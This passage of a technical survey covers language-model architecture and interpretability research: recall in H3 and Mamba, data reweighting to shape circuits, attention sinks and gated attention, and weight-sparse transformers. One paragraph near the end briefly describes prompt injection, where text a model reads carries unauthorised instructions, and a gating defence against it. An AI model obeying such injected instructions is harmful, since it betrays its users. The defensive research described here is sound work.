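| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap on real text as well as on the tasks. But the tasks are only a rough guide to performance on text, because S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tasks and worse on text. With two ordinary attention layers in each model, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers supply most of the recall that Gated State Spaces lacks. The comparison also changes the shift and the multiplications together, so it can't show how much the shift contributed.

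Fu and colleagues trained hybrids of H3 and attention with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers because they carry a fixed-size state, not because of the circuit.

### Where recall still failed

Designs that score perfectly on a synthetic task can still trail attention in language modeling. For *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that H3 and similar designs trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They then separated out the tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as the surname in a second mention of "Tim Rice". These tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On them, a transformer with 70 million parameters outperformed a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Hyena, one of the alternatives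 to attention.

The earlier tasks were too easy because they used a small vocabulary and had only one question per sequence, always in the same place. In Arora and colleagues' version, the model reads "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and must then give the number that followed each of A, C, F, E and B, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Two-layer attention models solved this at every length from 64 to 512 tokens using vectors of 64 numbers. To exceed 90% accuracy, the rival designs needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

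Arora and colleagues attribute this to these designs' use of *convolutions*, which are weighted sums over earlier tokens. The weights depend on distance and stay the same for every text, but the matching token may be 9 places back in one text and 200 in another. To test this explanation, they added three attention layers that acted only at certain tokens to a simple convolutional model of their own. The table gives perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters.

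| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| + attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| + attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| + attention at tokens the model selects | 9.59 | 2.61 | 10.58 |
| + attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

The random row is the important control because it adds the same kind of layer without targeting recall. That layer made the model worse at this size, and it helped a smaller model much less than attention at repeated tokens did, which is good evidence that the missing ability was recall. But attention at all tokens beat attention at repeated tokens by 1.59 points on the *other* tokens, so it must do something useful besides exact recall.

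In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues cite both Anthropic studies for the claim that recall predicts in-context learning, and say that designers adopted recall tasks for this reason. They also trace associative recall to 1969. The induction-head circuit made this old test newly relevant to language models. The paper's own evidence comes from losses on different kinds of tokens, not from examining the trained networks' internals.

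### From Mamba to short convolutions

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, identifies the same problem in H3 and its relatives: the rule for updating the state doesn't change with the input. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in December 2023, makes the update depend on the current token, so the model can keep some tokens and ignore others. Gu and Dao tested this on an induction task, for which they cited Olsson and colleagues. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba still solved the task at about a million tokens. As with H3, the test came from the induction circuit, but Mamba solves it with a mechanism that looks quite different from a pair of attention heads.

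Mamba's layers also contain a short convolution over the current token and the three before it, which is a more flexible version of H3's shift. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, from 2025, add a similar weighted sum of neighbouring tokens at several points in a network, including in ordinary transformers. He argues that neighbouring tokens need a way to exchange information that takes less computation than attention, and reports gains mainly on synthetic tests of reasoning and knowledge. Previous-token heads are an example of attention passing information between neighbouring tokens, but his argument is about information flow in general and doesn't depend on knowing about induction heads.

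Short convolutions are now common in hybrid models. Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, both from 2025, use them in their recurrent layers, alongside a smaller number of full attention layers. A short convolution applied to keys is similar to the smeared key. It would be the same operation if it summed only two tokens, with weights that add up to one and are the same for every entry of the vector. This similarity doesn't show that research on circuits influenced these models, because the success of short convolutions in H3 and Mamba gave later designers sufficient reason to include them.

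### Choosing data to build a circuit

Training data also affects which circuits form. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes small transformers that first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later induction. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose a structure they want and try to find the data that would produce it.

Their method uses *susceptibilities*. For an attention head, they estimate how far its weights can vary before the loss rises, then ask how that quantity would change if the training data gave slightly more weight to a particular token in its context. Collecting these estimates in a matrix $\chi$ gives

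$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh_{\mathrm{opt}}=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\mathrm{target}},$$

where $dh$ is a small change in the data and $d\mu$ is the resulting change in the internal measurements. The second equation runs the first in reverse. The pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the target, if the data can produce it at all.

Wang and Murfet changed how induction heads formed in a two-layer transformer by reweighting its training loss. The model had 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads and no MLPs, and earlier work had linked one direction in its susceptibilities to the induction circuit. They scored training tokens along that direction and multiplied the loss on the tokens most associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models with each setting. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while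 multipliers of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and match patterns more strongly. Models trained with the loss unchanged usually had one induction head, and those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

The intervention had drawbacks. On the original data, models with unchanged weights reached the lowest loss, so more induction heads did not make a better language model. Suppressing induction also changed how heads responded to numbers and parts of words. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Arora and colleagues' search for repeated pairs would probably find many of the same tokens, so it would be useful to test whether a rule that needs less computation could replace the susceptibilities.

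Wang and Murfet's second experiment is harder to imitate with a simple rule. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because a model that only counts will accept them.

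To choose between the methods, Wang and Murfet used the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. If halving the permitted excess loss leaves only an eighth of the workable weight settings near a solution, its coefficient is $-\log_2(1/8)=3$. In Bayesian theory, when two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more likely. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the coefficient of one method more than that of the other. Ordinary training may also follow the Bayesian preference, a hypothesis that has some support.

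The susceptibilities identified strings that would be correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both methods reject these strings, but the strings should make the nesting solution more demanding. When the data included more of them, all 100 retrained models learned to count. Mean accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 with the original data to 0.004.

Pushing models towards checking the nesting was less successful. Wang and Murfet added strings whose counts were off by two, expecting these to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. Both solutions' coefficients fell instead, but the nesting solution's fell further, so mean accuracy still rose as intended, to 0.497. They suggest that the changes may have been too large for equations that assume very small ones.

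### Reading and controlling the results

H3 and its successors improved on recall, perplexity and speed, which are what their designers measured. Better recall makes a model more responsive to what the user puts in the prompt, but the user still can't see why the model produced an answer.

Some of these designs might still be easier to interpret. In a model with smeared keys, one learned number per head shows how much that head relies on the preceding token, and one head can implement a pattern that otherwise needs two. In Arora and colleagues' design, attention at repeated tokens follows a rule that anyone can check. Neither study tested whether its design helps people explain an output. Fu and colleagues constructed weights by hand that let H3 solve associative recall, but a trained model may solve it differently.

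Replacing attention may also make parts of a model harder to inspect. Attention weights at least show which earlier positions a head drew on, whereas a recurrent state blends many tokens into a fixed number of values. Barez and colleagues list extending interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

*Patterning* comes closest to control, since it changes which algorithm a model learns without adding any example that the two algorithms would label differently. Only whoever trains the model has this control, and they have to use it before there is any output to inspect. Someone who later finds that a model counts brackets instead of checking their nesting would have to train a new one, and even with data chosen to favour nesting, the new model might also learn to count.

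## Attention sinks and the redesign of attention

An induction head copies from an earlier match, but many positions have none. When no token is relevant to a head, the head often puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a language model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

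The first token is often just a marker for the start of the text, but models depend on it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that Xiao and colleagues described this dependence in 2023 while trying to make models read long streams of text through a sliding window. The models' predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens left the window, and keeping four of them in memory restored the predictions.

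Sinks usually occur with *massive activations*, a few entries in the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. These cause rounding errors when a computer stores activations in low precision, so engineers have a practical reason to remove them.

### Why softmax favours a sink

Softmax turns a head's scores $s_j$ into attention weights that sum to 1:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

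If four tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head adds the average of their *value vectors* (the information it copies from each position) to the residual stream, even if none of the four is relevant.

To add almost nothing, the head needs a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first of the four tokens has such a vector and scores 5, while the others still score 0. The first token then gets 98% of the weight, and the head's output is close to zero.

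A designer could instead give the softmax an extra score that doesn't belong to any token. If that score is 2, the denominator becomes $4+e^2\approx 11.4$. Each of the four tokens then gets about 0.09, for a total of about 0.35. The remaining 0.65 has no value vector attached, so the head's output shrinks to 35% of its former size without needing a sink token.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this explanation directly, using a task that calls for a response only at a trigger token. A model with one softmax head put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. Replacing softmax with a function whose weights needn't sum to 1, and changing nothing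 else, gave similar accuracy with almost no attention on the first token.

Rizwan's group instead changed the training objective, training the same small softmax model either to predict a token at every position or only to answer a question at the end. The first token received 31.6% of attention when the model predicted at every position and 4.9% when it only answered the question, while accuracy on the question barely changed. This fits the explanation, because a model that must produce an output at every position will often do so where a head has nothing useful to attend to.

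### Three changes to attention

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens called *registers* to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In these models, sinks often form on patches of plain background. A register is a learned token that corresponds to no part of the image. With $n$ patches and $m$ registers, a head's output at patch $i$ is

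$$o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}v_j+\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_{ir}v_r,$$

where all the weights together sum to 1. The registers absorb attention that would otherwise go to the background. Their value vectors can be large or small, so a register can also collect information and pass it on.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models put the extra score from the example above into the softmax itself. Each head learns one number, $b$, during training:

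$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model computes a share of attention for this sink and then discards that share without rescaling the other weights. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) traces a simpler version to Miller, who in 2023 proposed adding 1 to the denominator, which is the same formula with $b=0$.

Qiu and colleagues leave the softmax alone and multiply the head's output by a *gate*:

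$$o'_i=o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g).$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream at the current position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ turns each entry into a gate value between 0 and 1, where values near 0 suppress the head's output.

The sink term and the gate are closely related. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding a sink term is the same as running ordinary softmax attention and multiplying the result by

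$$g=\sigma\Big(\ln\sum_k e^{s_k}-b\Big).$$

In the example, the logarithm is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ and $b=2$, so $g=\sigma(-0.61)\approx 0.35$, as before. The sink term therefore closes a head when the head's scores are low. Qiu's gate has its own weights, so it can close a head regardless of the scores.

### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. Most comparisons used a 15-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides each MLP into many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token, so 2.54 billion parameters are active at a time. They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens. In the table, "largest activation" is the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

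| Variant | Mean gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output gate, one value per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output gate, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Output gate shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
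| Output gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Output gate limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

First-token attention almost disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and the gate can close. If sinks exist to switch off individual heads at particular positions, a replacement would need all three properties. A gate on the value vectors lacks the second property because it depends on the token that the head reads from.

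The size of the heads' outputs also suggests that the gate took over the sink's function. In the gated model, the average absolute value of these outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, close to the level in the model without a gate.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a similar pattern in separate experiments. Gates removed sinks when they were computed from the current residual stream, but not when they were based only on position or on the original token vector. However, removing the sinks had little effect on perplexity.

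In Qiu's own results, the gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 hardly reduced the attention sink, yet it achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. The gate on value vectors achieved more than three-quarters of that improvement and still left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than reducing the sink.

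Qiu and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit of gating comes from non-linearity. In ordinary attention, one matrix produces the value vectors and another maps the head's output back into the residual stream. Only a weighted sum separates them, so they act as one low-rank matrix, which limits what the head can compute. A gate between them removes this limit. Normalising each head's output at that point, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847, while a gate after the second matrix left it at 6.017. The result for the later gate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has already added the heads' outputs together by then, so the gate also can't close individual heads.

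Extra parameters don't explain the gain. The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through more attention heads gave a perplexity of 5.953. A gate with one value per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and gave a lower perplexity of 5.792.

### Stability and long texts

The next experiments used dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, in which every parameter is active for every token. Qiu and colleagues made the MLPs narrower in the gated models so that models with and without the gate had the same number of parameters. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, the gated model had a perplexity of 6.130, compared with 6.180 without the gate, and its accuracy on MMLU was 59.6%, compared with 59.1%. It also had far fewer sudden jumps in loss during training.

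The difference was larger in deeper, 48-layer models trained on a trillion tokens. At the learning rate chosen for the ungated model, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.363 to 7.101. At a learning rate about 50% higher, the ungated model failed to train, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078.

Qiu and colleagues think smaller activations may explain the stability, since they reduce rounding errors. But when the researchers capped the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, training still had problems at the higher learning rate, so large activations in the residual stream can't be the only cause of instability.

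To handle long texts, they continued training the 3.5-trillion-token models on sequences of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the context limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales how a model represents positions. The table gives scores on RULER, a benchmark for long texts.

| Model | 32,000, before YaRN | 32,000, after YaRN | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 79.5 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
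| Output gate | 79.8 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models performed about equally well, so the sink did little harm to the ungated one. The gate helped when the extension changed how the model represented positions. Qiu and colleagues suspect that YaRN disrupts the sinks that ungated models use to regulate attention, but they say they have no rigorous explanation.

Most of these researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the gate soon went into one of them, Qwen3-Next. The model uses the most effective version of the gate, according to the conference abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Alibaba Cloud said when announcing the model that the gate helps eliminate sinks and massive activations and keeps the model numerically stable. In *gated attention*, which explains the published code, Raschka writes that the gate appears in 12 of the model's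 48 layers and that the other 36 are recurrent. Qwen3-Next also changed its normalisation and its number of experts, so its overall performance is weak evidence of the gate's effect.

### One sink, several circuits

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces a sink through the weights of GPT-2 small, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with three very large entries. Every attention head also adds a fixed vector, the *query bias*, to the query it computes for the current token. The head's key weights align this bias with the three entries, so position 1 gets a high attention score from every later position, whatever the text.

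They tested this account on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. On average, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56.3% of their attention to position 1 in layers 4 to 11. Removing the query bias reduced this to 25.1%. Swapping the signals that the first MLP produces for positions 1 and 2 reduced it to 3.5%. Zeroing the three columns of key weights that read the enormous entries reduced it to 36.7%, while zeroing three random columns had no effect. Erasing the first token but keeping its position left the sink almost unchanged at 56.1%.

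Removing the query biases this circuit uses may not prevent sinks, because many models without query biases still form strong ones. Sinks also appear in transformers without MLPs and in those without position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that training produces sinks from whatever components are available, and they warn that architectural changes may fail for this reason. Their warning applies most clearly to changes that remove a component. A gate adds another way to switch off a head, which reduces the need for a sink.

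Some attention sinks add information instead of switching a head off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of sink in vision transformers. *No-op* sinks have value vectors near zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing. *Broadcast* sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and add the same information at many positions. The two look alike in a map of attention weights, but setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero hardly affected the model's final representation of the image, whereas doing the same to a broadcast sink changed it substantially.

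Fesser and colleagues then trained vision transformers with Qiu's gate. The gate reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate route for shared information and a penalty for sending it through attention reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. In an existing model with registers, most sinks had moved to the registers, and both kinds were still present.

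Counting sinks is also a poor way to judge a design. Using the separate route and its penalty without the gate produced the fewest broadcast sinks, 0.04 per image, but accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification test, fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

These results come from image models, where each position can attend to both earlier and later ones. If gated language models also develop broadcast sinks, Qiu and colleagues could have missed them, because their measurements count only attention to the first token. They do note that the gate strengthened the model's tendency to attend to individual tokens in the last layer.

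Rizwan's group tried to reproduce the gate's effect in language models with about a million parameters. With the gate, average first-token attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but three training runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so a difference this small could easily be chance. Their gates also stayed mostly open, with a mean value of 0.686 after only 1,500 training steps. Qiu's limited gate had a similar mean, 0.653, and also left most of the sink in place. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that they did not really test the mechanism. Their result does show that including a gate isn't enough, because the model also has to learn to close it.

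### Analysis, trial and readability

Qiu and colleagues began by studying gates, which many architectures contain but whose separate contribution nobody had measured. In one existing design, they removed everything except the gate and found that most of the gain remained. They then compared where to put the gate, how to share it and which function to compute it with. They hadn't set out to remove the attention sink, but examined it while explaining which versions worked.

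But the idea of gating attention to prevent sinks is older. Qiu's group cites *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues, which added gates to smaller text and image models. The gates helped attention heads do nothing, which removed outliers so that the models would work at low precision. Miller's extra 1 in the denominator also came from noticing that softmax doesn't let a head attend to nothing. In both cases, the change to the architecture came from an explanation of what the sink does.

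The detailed circuit work came too late to guide the gate's design. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call Qiu's explanation "largely phenomenological", and their own analysis of why the gate works appeared after Qwen3-Next had adopted it. Earlier reasoning about softmax correctly identified the kind of change that would remove no-op sinks, but researchers chose the specific version by trial and error. That reasoning also doesn't predict the improvements in perplexity that occur even when the sink remains.

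The gate could make models easier to inspect. In the version with one gate value per head, a researcher can read how far each head's gate is open at each token, and changing that value directly changes the output. This version performed almost as well as the best one, which has 128 gate values per head and is harder to summarise.

Gated attention maps can also mislead, because a head may attend strongly to a token while its gate discards nearly all of the result. Ordinary attention maps have the same problem when the token's value vector is close to zero. None of these studies tested whether people could explain a gated model's outputs more accurately, so the evidence for better behaviour is much stronger than the evidence for transparency.

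The choice of design also affects how people can control the model later. *Heads of Security* adds trainable gates to attention scores to make models more resistant to *prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads contains unauthorised instructions. With a sink term, lowering every token's score by the same amount reduces the tokens' combined weight, whereas in ordinary softmax attention it changes nothing. In the example with four tokens and a sink score of 2, lowering the four scores by 1 reduces their combined weight from 35% to 17%. *Heads of Security* therefore also gates the sink's score when it applies its method to gpt-oss, so that adding the gates doesn't alter the model before training.

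## Training language models in which most weights are zero

Engineers adopted gated attention because it improved performance and stability, and any gain in interpretability was incidental. Other researchers have redesigned language models mainly to make them easier to interpret. They try to reduce superposition, in which a neuron helps store many features and so has no single meaning.

### Making neurons compete

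*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to discourage superposition. It uses the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the function $u\odot\mathrm{softmax}(u)$, in the MLP so that large activations suppress smaller ones. For example, activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). SoLU also weakens a feature spread over several neurons more than one concentrated in a single neuron. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

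SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, as one would expect if superposition is useful. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their spread. With this addition, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

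To measure interpretability, some of the researchers examined neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They examined 60 neurons from each model, so the increase in the largest model is about five neurons and could be chance.

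The normalisation also brought back the overlapping features. Its output depends only on the relative sizes of the activations, so (0.2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) produce the same output. When no concentrated feature is active, the normalisation restores a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after normalisation than before. This check was informal and not blinded.

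The evaluators looked at activations before the normalisation, where the spread-out features are barely visible. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these features are essential to the model's performance and may be harder to study than in an ordinary model. They have since added a note that strong activations are a poor guide to whether a neuron has a single meaning, and that people designing models to have such neurons probably shouldn't rely on them. The 60% is therefore the share of neurons that make sense at first glance.

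### Many small experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to separate features, because with enough small experts, each could specialize narrowly. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, built models with 262,144 experts in every layer. They kept the number of parameters manageable by forming each expert from one of 512 stored first halves and one of 512 stored second halves. The better of their two versions, with 1.4 billion parameters, averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for a slightly smaller dense model trained in the same way. Park and colleagues also report changing the model's knowledge of a subject or a language, and making its output less toxic, without degrading its general performance. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* presents another design, MoE-X, with the same goal.

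Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already be easier to interpret than dense ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a probe on a single neuron in an expert can often detect a concept almost perfectly, whereas probes on single neurons in dense models do badly. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* examines six mixture-of-experts models and finds that a token's route through several layers is more specialised than any one expert. Both findings could be right, since an expert whose neurons specialise in different concepts would still respond to unrelated things as a whole.

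### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its experts at a time, but nearly all its weights are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This is a different group from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who proposed the causal criterion for interpretability by design.

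In a dense transformer, each neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream, so a model can spread a feature over many entries without extra connections. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a feature uses up connections needed elsewhere. Gao and colleagues could also widen the model without adding nonzero weights, which provided more neurons and reduced the need for features to share them.

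The researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger language models. After each training step, they kept the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. If they kept half the entries of a matrix containing 0.9, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.02, only 0.9 and −0.6 would remain. The optimiser continued to update the weights set to zero, so one could return if its update was large enough.

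The researchers started with a dense model and steadily reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training until it reached the target, a process called *annealing*. In most parts of the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations. One part of the model remained dense, a table of which token tends to follow which. The model adds the table's entries to its final logits. The table is easy to read on its own, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

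### Cutting out a circuit

To compare how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to determine whether a variable is a set or a string, and so whether `.add` or `+=` should follow the variable's name.

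For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They divided the network into *nodes*, such as single neurons and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Their pruning method gives each node a switch $m_i$, which is either 0 or 1, and replaces its activation $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\bar{x}_i,$$

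where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training data. A node that is switched off therefore stays at its average whatever the input. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce the errors on the task and the number of nodes still on. The target was usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model. The two models predicted ordinary code about equally well, so worse overall performance doesn't explain the sparse model's smaller circuits.

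Gao and colleagues then ran two ablation tests. When they held every node outside a circuit at its average activation, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. When they ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuit was also necessary.

They preferred this kind of ablation to activation patching, which misses anything that is the same in both prompts. In the task about sets and strings, for example, both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would overlook the part of the circuit that copies the name. Holding that part at its average over all the training data removes the name, so the pruning method has to keep that part.

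### How the model closes a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it does the task almost perfectly.

In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Both write their values to the residual stream at the mark's position.

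A later attention head uses the first value as its key and the second as the information to copy. At the position where the string should end, the head's query is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, which has the largest key, and copies the second value from there. If that value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, a result near +1 raises the logit of the closing double mark, and a result near −1 raises the logit of the closing single mark.

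A reader can follow this mechanism from the opening mark to the answer and could predict the effect of reversing the sign of the second neuron. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes with activation patching. They also tested whether the query is constant. Holding it constant raised the loss on general training text by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. This simplification therefore leaves out about 18% of the query's effect on that text, although it may be accurate enough for closing strings.

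The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of these parts have a single meaning across all the training data. The circuit explains how the model closes strings, but not everything that each part does.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

In another task, the model must decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages these detections over all the tokens so far. A second head uses a high average as evidence that one list is inside another.

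This method will probably fail on long lists. Suppose each detected opening bracket counts as 1 and a 20-token list contains two. The average is 0.1, compared with 0.05 for a list of the same length with one opening bracket, so a threshold of 0.07 distinguishes them. If the list with two opening brackets grows to 80 tokens and no more are added, the average falls to 0.025, which is below the threshold, and the model will probably close only one bracket instead of two.

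Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model and found that it did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list could also make the sparse model close too many brackets.

This is stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted how the complete model would behave on inputs not used in the pruning. It also shows that testers can use a readable circuit to choose inputs on which the model is likely to fail.

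The bracket circuit took more work to extract than the string circuit. After checking that some parts were redundant, Gao and colleagues removed them by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They interpreted three circuits in all, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

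### The cost of sparse weights

Setting more weights to zero while holding the total number of weights fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. The same number of connections can be arranged in more ways in a wider network, so the network can compute more functions, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

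Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. More training data did not solve the problem, because it improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because of the hardware. Graphics processors multiply matrices quickly by loading solid blocks of numbers into specialised circuits, but the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. On an Nvidia H100, the specialised circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The optimiser must also compute updates for weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become nonzero later.

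Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind will probably never be as capable as the best dense models. They propose building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. This would help only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. The shared bracket failure suggests that they do, but it is only one example.

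### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one. *Bridges* before each attention and MLP part translate activations between the sparse and dense models. Each bridge's encoder predicts the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

The researchers also trained the sparse model to work in mixed runs, because good translation alone would not show that the two models compute in the same way. One run might use the dense model for the first two layers, translate the activations, and finish in the sparse model. Another might start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. In both cases, training pushed the final prediction towards what the dense model would have produced alone.

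A bridge allows someone to choose a readable entry in the sparse model and change the corresponding direction in the dense one. If the entry has value $c$ on the current prompt and $c'$ on a prompt with the opposite property, the change to the dense activations is

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,(c'-c)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the decoder's direction for that entry, after an adjustment for scale, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

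They tried this on a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the entry for quotation mark type. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, the prompt ended in `return True`, which a new line should follow. They changed an entry that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, as `while True` should. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

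This gives some control over an ordinary model, but only on two tasks and through entries that the researchers chose by hand. A simpler method might work just as well. Researchers could run the dense model on strings with single and double quotation marks, then add the difference between its average activations on the two types. Comparing the two methods would show how much the sparse model contributes.

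A sparse model is interpretable by design, but when bridges connect it to a dense model, it becomes a separate tool for explaining that model, as a sparse autoencoder is. Its explanations of the dense model are accurate only to the extent that the two models match.

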